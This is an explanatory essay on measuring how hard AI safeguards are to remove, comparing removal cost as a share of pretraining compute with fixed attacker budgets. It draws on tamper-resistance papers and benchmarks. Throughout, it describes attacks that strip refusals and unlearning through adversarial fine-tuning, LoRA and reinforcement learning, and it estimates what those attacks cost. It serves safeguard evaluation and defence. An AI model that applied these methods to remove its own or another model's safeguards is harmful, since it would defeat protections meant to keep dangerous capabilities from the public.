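# Measuring safeguard durability as a share of pretraining compute

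## What it means to measure a safeguard against pretraining compute

A safeguard is a protection that developers build into an AI model, and its durability is the effort needed to remove it. Durability matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and train further, and for closed models whose parameters have been stolen. In both cases the attacker has the whole model and can keep training it until the protection fails. One way to measure durability is to divide the computation this extra training needs by the computation used in the model's original training run. On that measure, a safeguard counts as robust only if removing it takes a meaningful share of the original computation, say 1%.

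### Training, and what an attacker gets with the weights

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set most of their values during pretraining. They cut an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), have the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjust the weights to reduce the prediction errors. They adjust the weights after each batch of text, and each adjustment is called a training step. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained a family of research models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, at 4.2 million tokens a step, for roughly 131,000 steps.

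Fine-tuning is the same process applied to a finished model, with a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach that assistant to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker can use it to teach the model to comply instead, often with very little data. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that ten harmful examples were enough to disrupt a model's safety mechanisms. The usual explanation for this fragility is that refusal training changes only how the model responds and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Two other kinds of safeguard target the knowledge itself. Unlearning is training after pretraining that tries to remove what a model already knows. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the pretraining text, so that an attacker has to teach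 the model something new.

Companies that serve a closed model over the internet can also screen requests and answers with separate filters, watch accounts for misuse, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. None of these defences works once the weights are released. A filter is a separate program, so anyone running the model on their own machine can leave it out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

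The remaining safeguards are properties of the weights themselves, which the attacker can change. Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, the useful question about a safeguard is how much fine-tuning it takes to remove it.

### Why steps and tokens do not compare

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability in steps or tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to undo the safeguard. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, claimed resistance to hundreds of steps. O'Brien and colleagues claimed 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens for their filtered models, a result that *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes. Researchers have not agreed on a unit. Casper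 and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as metrics all in use, and *TamperBench* (2026) starts from the premise that the field has no systematic way to measure resistance.

Steps are the worst of these units because whoever runs the training chooses how many tokens each step covers, and attackers tend to use very few. In the *Deep Ignorance* attack, a step covered 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each, or about 33,000 tokens in all, which is 1/128 of a pretraining step on the same model. At that size, 10,000 steps is nearly 8% of the number of steps in pretraining but less than 0.06% of the tokens.

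Comparisons between papers have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues collected the largest attack settings reported in earlier work. Łucki and colleagues used up to 3,000 steps with one example per batch, while Tamirisa and colleagues used up to 500 steps with batches of up to 128. The first attack has six times as many steps, but it processes 3,000 examples where the second could process as many as 64,000.

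Counting tokens removes that problem but doesn't account for model size. Every token has to pass through the model's parameters, so fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes about ten times as much computation for a model with 70 billion parameters as for one with 7 billion. Readers who are told that two safeguards both "withstood 300 million tokens" learn little about how much computation it would take to break either one unless they also know the sizes of the models.

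### Counting operations

The unit that allows for both batch size and model size is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers rarely measure it directly. They estimate it with a rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training algorithm computes how the error depends on the model's internal values and on each weight, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds 4 more. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the same factor in its estimates.

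The formula that estimates training compute from parameter and token counts is an approximation with known errors. Its simple form leaves out a part of the calculation that grows with the length of the passage. It also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, *LLMCarbon* (2023) puts a different parameter count into the formula. Real runs can also use more operations than the formula counts. O'Brien and colleagues found that theirs used about 8.32 operations per parameter per token, mainly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. Many researchers prefer the formula anyway. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports theoretical operations instead of measured chip time so that differences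 in implementation do not distort comparisons between models.

### Removal cost and removal share

To turn this into a measure of durability, an evaluator first has to choose a recovery threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a safeguard counts as undone. For refusal, that level might be measured as the fraction of harmful requests that the model answers. For missing knowledge, it is usually a test score, and much of the literature uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. On a version of the biology questions from which O'Brien and colleagues had removed the easily guessed items, their unfiltered model scored 43% and a strongly filtered one about 35%. An attack that brings the filtered model to 39% would undo about half of the filter's effect. Whether that counts as removing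 the safeguard depends on the threshold, which could be the unfiltered model's score, the halfway point, or a fixed level that experts consider dangerous. The compute needed to remove the safeguard changes with that choice, sometimes by a lot.

The removal cost is the least compute or money known to bring the safeguarded model to the recovery threshold. Because it reflects only known attacks, later discoveries can lower it but not raise it. The removal share is the removal cost in compute divided by the model's pretraining compute.

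For an attacker who fine-tunes all the weights of a dense model, the fraction simplifies. The attack costs 6 × parameters × attack tokens, and pretraining cost 6 × parameters × pretraining tokens. The model is the same in both, so the 6 and the parameter count cancel:

removal share ≈ attack tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

In a hypothetical example, a model with 7 billion parameters is pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, and an attack reaches the recovery threshold after 100 million tokens.

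| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | 100% |
| One successful attack run | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.01% |
| Fifty trial runs of that length | 5 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.5% |
| What a 1% safeguard must withstand | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 1% |

The third row accounts for the attacker's failed runs. Attackers do not find the right settings on the first try. They try different learning rates, datasets and run lengths, and most of those runs fail. If only the successful run counts, a safeguard must withstand 10 billion tokens of training to meet a 1% standard. If the evaluator counts fifty runs of equal length, a safeguard meets the same standard by withstanding 200 million tokens per run. The second safeguard is fifty times weaker, yet both would be labelled "1%", so a removal share means little unless its accounting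 rule is stated.

Ten billion tokens is a great deal of specialised text. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* went twice through a collection of 24,453 papers, 305 million tokens in all, and an attacker would need some 65 passes through that collection to reach 10 billion. As an amount of computing it is less imposing. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 558 trillion operations per second on each of their H100 chips. At that speed the invented model's pretraining takes around 21,000 chip-hours, and 1% of it takes about 210, or nine days on a single chip. (A small fine-tuning job will seldom keep a chip that busy, so the real time would be longer.)

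The token shortcut holds only under its conditions, which many attacks don't meet. Many attackers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. By the accounting above, the attacker then skips about half of the backward pass, the part that computes changes to the frozen weights, and uses roughly 4 operations per parameter per token instead of the 6 needed for full fine-tuning. This lowers the removal share by about a third. LoRA's larger saving is in memory, which determines what kind of machine an attacker needs but isn't measured by a count of operations. Other attacks involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that robustness to fine-tuning is an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because someone who runs a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. If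 such a method reaches the recovery threshold, it sets the removal cost, which the ratio of tokens can't measure.

When the shortcut holds, the number of parameters cancels out, so the removal share depends on how long the developer trained the model and not on how big the model is. If the invented attack targeted a larger model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion pretraining tokens, the same 100 million tokens would take ten times as much computation, but the removal share would fall to a fifteenth of what it was, about 0.0007%. The larger model's safeguard would therefore be stronger when measured by the computation needed to remove it, but much weaker when measured by removal share.

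### The yardsticks in dispute

The main disagreement about the measure is over which of these comparisons should count. Some would judge a safeguard by its removal share, so that the bar rises with the size of the original training run. Others would fix an attacker budget, the money or computing time that a plausible attacker could spend, and require the safeguard to withstand it regardless of what the model cost to build. A third option is to compare against the replacement cost, which is what it costs today to get the same dangerous capability without the safeguarded model. The reasoning is that protection beyond that point has no benefit. One way to get a substitute is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of the old one. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a paper on image generators, sets distillation aside, remarking that no defence in the weights can withstand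 it even in principle.

Measuring safeguards by share of pretraining compute is so far a research goal and the subject of informal proposals. No developer or regulator appears to have adopted it as a standard. Henderson and colleagues described a research goal of this kind in 2023. Tamirisa and colleagues included a version of it in their assumptions. They assumed that an attacker will not use "a significant fraction" of pretraining compute, because an attacker willing to use that much could train a model without safeguards. They did not quantify "significant", and they reported durability in training steps.

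Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) contains the closest thing to an official figure. Its first version placed a model in a stricter safety class if the model showed certain dangerous capabilities either immediately or after additional work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". The figure defined how much additional work evaluators should consider when judging what a model could do. It did not set a minimum cost for removing a safeguard. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 2.2.

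The forum comment *What attack budget are you imagining defending against?* gives figures for attackers' budgets. It responds to a defence whose developers had tested it with a single pass over 10,000 samples. The commenter thought that a defender worried about China or a large terrorist group should plan for an attack budget of 1% to 10% of the cost of training from scratch, and that the budget could be at least $1 million for hobbyists unlocking a model. The commenter had thought about how to defend against the better-funded attackers and saw no promising way to do it.

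## The case for a share of pretraining compute

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives away the result of an expensive training run. Anyone who wanted that model's abilities for a harmful purpose would otherwise have had to train their own model, but can now adapt the released one, which may take a tiny fraction of the compute. On this view, a release is dangerous because it saves attackers compute, and a safeguard is good to the extent that it removes that saving. An ideal safeguard would remove all of it, so that an attacker who downloads the model would be no better off than one who starts from random weights.

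The argument is stronger when governments are trying to limit who can train large models. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) discusses the controls that the United States placed on exports of AI chips in 2022. Such controls may hinder pretraining, which needs a lot of specialised hardware. They do much less to stop someone who already has the weights, because adapting and running a finished model takes far less equipment. The paper cites a project that ran language models with billions of parameters on a MacBook Pro. A public release therefore lets an attacker skip the stage that the controls cover. If undoing the safeguard took about as much computation as pretraining, the attacker would still need the specialised hardware.

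Someone who removes the safeguard from an existing model avoids the cost of training their own. If removal costs $100,000, it uses up most of that saving when the model cost $150,000 to train, but almost none of it when the model cost $100 million. A fixed sum of money doesn't capture this difference.

### Task blocking

Henderson and colleagues first defined the idea precisely for models that anyone can fine-tune. They call it task blocking, which means training a model so that it stays useful for the tasks its developer wants but becomes so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". They call such a model self-destructing.

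Data costs, one of two kinds of cost to an attacker, matter when examples of the harmful task are scarce. The attacker might have only 50 labelled examples and no easy way to get more, and a pretrained model can perform well with so few. To measure that benefit, the evaluator takes the best performance anyone can get from the released model with those examples and subtracts the best performance from a randomly initialised model with the same examples and search effort. If the result is zero or negative, the released model gives the attacker no help.

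Compute costs matter when data is plentiful. A random model might then learn the task too, given enough training, and the benefit of the pretrained model is that it gets there sooner. Here Henderson and colleagues fix the performance level, p, and compare the computation needed to reach it:

compute saved at p = C(random weights, p) − C(released weights, p)

C is the computation an attacker spends trying ways of adapting a model until one of them reaches p. Failed attempts count because the attacker has to run them before finding the one that works, so C includes all fifty trial runs in the earlier example. Task blocking succeeds when the compute saved is zero or negative.

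If C(random weights, p) equals the compute of the original pretraining run, the removal share is C(released weights, p) divided by C(random weights, p). (Whether it does is the main difficulty with this view, discussed below.) Zero compute saved then means a removal share of 100%. A safeguard can meet a 1% standard and still save an attacker most of the compute. For the invented model that took 4.2 × 10²² operations to pretrain, an attacker who spends 1% of that on removal saves the other 99%. The argument from savings therefore supports 100% as the ideal and higher shares over lower ones, but it doesn't establish 1%, or any other figure, as the point at which a safeguard becomes good enough.

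Nobody needs to ask for a safeguard that takes more than 100% of pretraining compute to remove, because an attacker who finds the released weights harder to work with than random ones can discard them and train from scratch. Henderson and colleagues describe a milder version of this, in which the attacker resets parts of the network, or in the extreme most of it, to escape the safeguard. Each reset discards some of the value of pretraining, so the more the attacker resets, the more they have to retrain, up to a full new run. The most any safeguard in the weights can do is make the attacker pay what a new run costs today, which will fall below what the developer originally paid as training gets cheaper.

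### What the experiments measured

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson and colleagues ran a small test using BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. They wanted to keep the model good at identifying occupations while stopping anyone from adapting it to identify gender, which stood in for a harmful use such as a government sorting people by identity.

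Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, simulates the attack during training. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the gender task for several steps. An outer loop changes the original weights so that the fine-tuned copies do badly on gender while the original model still does well on occupation. Henderson and colleagues ran this for 50,000 steps. They then attacked the model with a search of 50 fine-tuning trials over learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to freeze, and repeated the search six times with different data and random seeds. They tuned these settings on the whole evaluation set, which a real attacker with little data could not do.

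The blocked model did about as well on gender as a randomly initialised one at every dataset size tested. An older method, which removes gender information from the model without rehearsing any fine-tuning, had no visible effect once the attacker fine-tuned. Rehearsing 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to keep performance near the random model's, although the attacker could train for up to 1,000.

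This is decent evidence that task blocking can work on a toy problem, but it only covers how much data adaptation requires. Henderson and colleagues left compute, larger models and other methods of adaptation to future work, so their paper has no measurements for the formula that best expresses the case for a share of pretraining compute.

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring it. They work mostly with image models and set the same target, that fine-tuning a protected model for a restricted task should take at least as much compute as training for that task from scratch. They call training from scratch the attacker's worst case, for the reason given above, and count the attacker as partly successful if fine-tuning the protected model works better than training from scratch but worse than fine-tuning an unprotected model. They also simulate fine-tuning, for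 50 rounds at a time, and alternate this with ordinary training to preserve the model's original ability.

In their main classification test, Deng and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on ten easy categories of photograph and tried to block its use on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 scores 10%. After 5,000 training iterations, a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the unprotected model reached about 85% when the attacker fine-tuned all its layers. The protected model reached 10.4% to 15.2%, depending on the fine-tuning strategy. Its accuracy on the original photographs fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

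They published accuracy at several points during training, which allows a rough estimate of what Henderson's formula would give with iterations as the unit of compute. The table uses the runs in which the attacker fine-tuned every layer.

| Accuracy to reach | From scratch | Unprotected model | Protected model | Iterations saved by the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | about 250 | 250 to 1,250 | more than 5,000 | none |
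| 62.7% | about 5,000 | 250 to 1,250 | more than 5,000 | 3,750 to 4,750 |
| 84% | more than 5,000 | 2,500 to 3,750 | more than 5,000 | more than 1,250 |

At a performance level of 62.7%, the unprotected model saves the attacker at least three quarters of the work and the protected one saves nothing, which is the result Deng and colleagues wanted. But at 49%, the unprotected model saves nothing either. After one pass through the data, the model trained from scratch had reached 49.1% and the pretrained one about 43%. This gap is comparable to the variation between the pretrained model's runs, and a better-tuned attack might well reverse it. A defender who chose 49% as the threshold could count a model with no safeguard as a success, so the measure is useful only at a performance level where pretraining helps.

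The protected model's entries are all lower bounds, because Deng and colleagues stopped at 5,000 iterations. The cutoff matters because a protected model may still be improving when the experiment ends, as it was in their test on an image generator. They tried to stop the model from learning to produce faces, and measured its error at removing noise from pictures of faces, where lower is better. The protected model's error fell from 0.913 after one pass through the data to 0.705 after twenty, while training from scratch reached 0.490 in ten. Deng and colleagues showed that removing the protection takes longer than the from-scratch run they compared it with, but they did not find out how much longer, or whether a different attack would be quicker.

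### From scratch, but which model?

Both experiments use a single-task baseline, which compares the attacker with someone who trains a randomly initialized model on only the harmful task. The removal share uses a whole-model baseline, the compute spent pretraining the original model. This can be much larger than the single-task baseline, because an attacker who wants one ability needs only the data relevant to it. For example, a model that writes software and translates between dozens of languages has had a lot of pretraining that someone who wants a single narrow skill wouldn't need.

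Henderson and colleagues found that a randomly initialized model could learn to identify gender in biographies with over 90% accuracy from ten examples if the pronouns were left in. Pretraining would have saved almost no compute on this task, so they replaced the pronouns to make it harder. With the pronouns left in, a safeguard that took 1% of BERT-tiny's pretraining compute to remove would have given no protection, because an attacker would have trained a new classifier in moments instead of using BERT-tiny.

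Suppose the model is again the one with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion pretraining tokens, and an attacker could get the same dangerous ability by training a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The specialised run would take 9 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual rule of thumb, or about 2% of the original pretraining compute. A safeguard that takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations to remove then scores 1% when measured against the original pretraining run and 47% when measured against the specialised run. Resistance beyond about 2% of the original pretraining compute adds no protection, since the attacker would train the specialised model instead.

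Proposals that aim to make an attacker start "from scratch" do not all mean the same thing by it:

| Proposal | What the attacker would otherwise do | Baseline | How much removal should cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Train a random model on the harmful task | Single task | At least as much |
| Deng and colleagues | Train a model on data from the restricted task | Single task | About as much, or more |
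| Tamirisa and colleagues | Train a new model without safeguards | Whole model | "A significant fraction", with no figure |
| The forum comment on attack budgets | Train a model from scratch | Whole model | More than 1% to 10% for the best-funded attackers |
| Tse and colleagues | Retrain fully | Whole model | Closer to retraining than to a few steps |

The last row comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases large open-weight models. At least one developer with models to protect has therefore taken up the aim. Tse and colleagues describe methods meant to make removing a safeguard take "efforts more comparable to full retraining" than to brief fine-tuning, but they give no percentage. They also report that robust versions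 have so far been hard to achieve, and cite an attack that broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Their advice to developers is therefore cautious. It includes testing what a model can do after adversarial fine-tuning, but it doesn't require that removing a safeguard take some minimum effort before a model is released.

The right baseline probably depends on what the safeguard withholds. An attacker who removes trained refusal can use all of the model's abilities for any task, so the fair comparison is with a training run that produces a model of the same general ability. If the safeguard instead works by keeping knowledge of one subject out of the model, the attacker wants that knowledge plus enough general ability to use it. A randomly initialised model trained only on a few hundred million tokens of biology papers would not be useful to a weapons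 programme, because it could barely process ordinary text. Much of the original pretraining is therefore relevant even to a narrow harmful task, but some of it surely isn't, and none of these proposals measures how much.

A developer knows how much compute its own pretraining run took, which is a practical reason to prefer the whole-model baseline even where it is too generous to defenders. The single-task baseline requires someone to find the least compute that can train a dangerous specialist model from scratch, which involves failed runs. This might take an afternoon for a classifier of small images, but for help with biological weapons it would mean building the capability that the safeguard is supposed to keep from people. A defender who searched badly would also overestimate the baseline and set too high a target for the safeguard.

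### Where 1% to 10% could come from

The savings argument doesn't determine the percentage. The most specific numbers in circulation come from a comment exchange on a forum post, *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, whose contact author is Domenic Rosati. The post sets out a programme for making it impossible, hard or expensive to train a model towards chosen behaviours, and credits *Self-Destructing Models* with introducing the topic. One of its open questions is how to quantify and guarantee the expense a defence adds when it can't prevent the training outright.

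The exchange began when the commenter on attack budgets described earlier objected that the defence under discussion had faced only a tiny attack. The commenter put attack budgets at 1% to 10% of the cost of training from scratch for the best-funded attackers and at least $1 million for hobbyists. These two measures agree only for models of a certain size, since $1 million is 1% of a $100 million training run, 10% of a $10 million run and all of a $1 million run. The commenter didn't explain where the percentages came from, and they seem to be a judgement about what such groups would be willing to spend. The commenter was pessimistic about defending against attacks at that level, even with defences that try to make the model hard to fine-tune for any purpose instead of blocking particular subjects.

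In reply, the author conceded that the test attacks were "baby" sized and that groups that can afford to train from scratch would probably be unaffected by defences of this kind. The author still saw value in stopping everyone with a smaller budget, and added a scenario in which the richest attackers matter as well. In this scenario, future models cost billions or trillions of dollars to train, and governments can trace large training runs by tracking chips and data centres, an approach known as compute governance. A rich attacker then can't quietly train a substitute. If removing the safeguard takes a run of similar size, they can't quietly do that either, so a defence close to the ceiling becomes valuable even against attackers who could easily pay to remove it.

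This is the best available argument for caring about safeguard removal that takes compute near the top of the range, but it seems to me the wrong basis for a universal percentage.

Monitors detect training runs above an absolute size, so the share of pretraining compute that reaches this threshold differs from model to model. Suppose monitors could spot any run above 10²⁵ operations. For a model that took 10²⁷ operations to pretrain, a removal share of 1% would reach the threshold. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁵, the share would have to be 20%. If a model took less than 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, even complete retraining would go unnoticed, so no safeguard could force an attacker into a detectable run.

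If an attacker reaches 1% of pretraining compute through fifty equal trial runs, each run uses only 0.02%, and a monitor looking for large runs may see nothing unusual. Henderson's formula rightly includes all fifty in the attacker's total compute, but detection also depends on the size of each run and on whether anyone can link them. Monitors would also need to see into the attacker's data centres, which is plausible for a criminal group renting chips from a cloud company but much harder for a state that owns its chips. The commenter proposed 1% to 10% for that second kind of attacker.

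## The case for a fixed budget in money or computing time

An attacker's resources do not depend on what the developer spent. A criminal group with $20,000 can spend the same amount whether the model it downloads cost $100,000 or $500 million to train. On this view, assessors should identify the attackers they are worried about, estimate what those attackers can afford, and judge whether the safeguard would hold against them.

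Converting shares into money makes the disagreement concrete:

| Cost of the training run | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| $500 million | $50,000 | $5 million | $50 million |

Attackers are limited by money, and a safeguard that looks strong as a share of pretraining compute can be cheap to remove. On the cheapest of these models, a removal share of 10% comes to $10,000, which many individuals could find if they wanted to. On the most expensive model, a share of 0.01% comes to $50,000, probably more than most criminals could put into a computing project with an uncertain result. The small model's safeguard is therefore a thousand times stronger when measured by share, but five times weaker when measured by money.

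A fixed budget can also set a target that no safeguard can meet, since an attacker never has to spend more on removing a safeguard than on training a new model. If the developer of a $100,000 model is worried about people with $1 million, a safeguard in the weights can't stop them, and the developer needs to know whether the model would be dangerous without it. A percentage doesn't show this limit, since even a $100,000 model can score 100%.

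### Naming the attacker

Published assessments often describe attackers without saying what they can spend. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single machine and public tools for fine-tuning, LoRA and model editing.
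- Professional teams can fine-tune all of a model's weights and engineer a whole system around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own team.

The framework gives no compute or dollar figure for any tier, so an evaluator can't use the tiers to pass or fail a safeguard. A rough conversion is possible for skilled developers. A single training machine usually holds eight chips. If these are H100s, a week's use comes to 1,344 chip-hours, or about $3,400 if they are rented at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. For the invented model with 7 billion parameters, an attack using 1% of its pretraining compute took about 210 chip-hours. A skilled developer could run that attack in a little over a day for about $525, so a safeguard that met the 1% standard would fail against the second-lowest tier.

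The tiers also interact, as Tse and colleagues point out. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run, so the safeguards have to be removed only once. For a public model, the relevant budget may therefore be that of the best-funded person willing to share the altered weights, even if that person intends no harm. This already happens with refusals. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fewer people would presumably restore a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens and release it, but a single release would be enough to give ordinary users access.

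Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI simulated an adversary with machine-learning expertise and the ability to collect specialised data (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The adversary also had strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers instead of giving it text to imitate. The paper gives "7 figures USD in GPU hours" as an example of the adversary's compute budget, which means $1 million to just under $10 million. It assumes that the adversary lacks the expertise and compute to train a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch, so even this fixed budget has an upper limit that depends on the model.

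Wallace and colleagues then carried out the attack themselves, using reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell close to 0%, and with mild tuning the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it for biology, with web browsing and specialised data, and for hacking competitions. On OpenAI's tests, the trained model still scored below o3 overall. OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below its "High" risk level, and the comparison contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

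In that study, Wallace and colleagues were measuring how dangerous the model could become once its refusals were gone, so a generous budget was the cautious choice. Someone testing whether a safeguard is durable enough to deter criminals might reasonably assume much less money.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Tse and colleagues describe the staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners examined the model before its weights became public, but their description includes no attacker budget.

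### What the *Deep Ignorance* attack cost

Comparing a safeguard with a budget requires a price for the attack, and such prices are rougher than they look. A figure of about $200 circulates for the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that the filtered models reportedly withstood. The usual formula gives the amount of computation:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

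An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the number format common for training, and 40% of that is a reasonable rate for a well-run job. At that rate the attack takes just under nine hours on one chip and costs about $22.

O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s but have more memory. They did four runs, two that trained all the weights and two that used LoRA. They don't make clear whether the 17 hours covered one run or all four, which makes a large difference to the cost.

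| What is counted | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One run, by the formula | 8.7 | $22 |
| One run, if 17 hours covered all four | 8.5 | $21 |
| One run, if each took 17 hours | 34 | $85 |
| All four runs, if each took 17 hours | 136 | $340 |

The $200 figure is within this range. It would follow from 34 chip-hours at nearly $6 each, or from 80 chip-hours at $2.50 each. Casper and colleagues, in a paper whose first two authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, suggest that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost "tens of dollars". That cost agrees with the formula, but finishing so quickly would require many chips at once. With 16 chips, one for each passage in a step, the run would take about half an hour if the work divided perfectly.

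None of these figures is the cost of removing the safeguard, because O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models had not regained the missing knowledge when the attack ended. The figures also leave out any earlier runs an attacker would need to find good settings. Fifty runs would cost $1,100 at $22 each, or $10,000 at $200 each.

For a decision about release, though, the difference between $22 and $340 hardly matters, because a hobbyist could pay either. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. They argue that anyone equipped to run 100 steps almost certainly has the compute, code and expertise to run more, and that a few thousand extra steps add very little to the cost. If that is right, an attacker's main expense is preparing to run the first step, and a safeguard that only adds steps will deter few attackers.

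### The budgets in benchmarks

Researchers who compare safeguards across many models also have to decide how hard the attacker tries. They usually set this as a number of steps and trials, and the resulting attacks cost very little money.

In *TamperBench*, the attacker has full access to the weights and gets 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model. An automatic search chooses settings such as the learning rate. Each trial runs for 16 to 1,024 steps, with 16 examples per step and at most 2,048 tokens per example. The examples come from a set of 1,350. *TamperBench* reports the most harmful model among those that lost no more than 10% of their score on a general knowledge test. It sets this limit because fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it is little help to an attacker, even if it agrees to everything.

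*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) gave every model the same 500 steps of full fine-tuning, with eight passages of up to 2,048 tokens in each step. It tested the models every 100 steps, because a safeguard that holds for 400 steps is stronger than one that fails at step 50, even if both models end up in the same state. Each test multiplied the model's error rate on WMDP's biology questions by its average score on general tests, and the products from the whole run were combined into one number.

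That number is hard to use for someone with a particular attacker in mind, because it combines the results at 100, 200 and 500 steps. The separate results would show whether the safeguard holds at each budget. The number also combines durability with general ability. The lowest-scoring model, protected by the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, kept a high error rate on the biology questions but had lost most of its general ability.

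The limits on steps, examples and tokens cap the cost of each attack. The figures below assume full fine-tuning at 40% of an H100's peak speed.

| Attack | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| *TamperTest*, one run | 1 minute, $0.05 | 17 minutes, $0.70 |
| *TamperBench*, one run of maximum length | 5 minutes, $0.20 | 68 minutes, $2.80 |
| *TamperBench*, 40 runs of maximum length | 3.4 hours, $8.50 | 45 hours, $113 |

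Real runs would process fewer tokens because many examples are shorter than the limit, although small jobs also waste more of a chip's time. Even so, the most expensive entry is about one nine-thousandth of the smallest budget in Wallace and colleagues' range. Passing either benchmark would therefore show only that a safeguard can resist an attacker with a very small budget. The benchmarks are much more useful for exposing weak safeguards, and in *TamperBench* none of the 21 models withstood every attack.

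The settings also determine which defences look successful. *TamperBench* tested a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples, against Booster, a defence that trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the weakened attack on one model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.56 without Booster and 0.07 with a version of Booster tuned against that attack. The full-strength attack scored at least 0.82 on every version tested. Both attacks used LoRA, and by the same arithmetic a single run of either costs less than $2. A paper that reported only the weakened attack could have presented Booster as a success.

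### Data and skill

Computing time is only part of what an attacker pays for. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may become the main bottleneck. They note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, which is more than a thousand times the estimated $200 cost of the attack that used them. They suggest that collecting high-quality data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts.

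The WMDP figure probably overstates what an attacker would spend, because it includes the work of writing and checking exam questions, while the attack trained the model on published papers. Data is also easy to copy, so once someone has shared a useful collection, later attackers get it for free. But WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and texts that would teach a model actual weapons knowledge may be much harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort of building such a dataset and its effect on a model is poorly understood.

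The data needed to remove refusals is far easier to get. Existing public collections contain plenty of harmful requests with compliant answers, and Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers prompted a safety-trained model to produce the harmful examples itself. More data helps the attacker somewhat. In *TamperBench*, enlarging a set of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the score of the best attacks on one model from about 0.63 to about 0.7, so the first 64 examples caused most of the damage.

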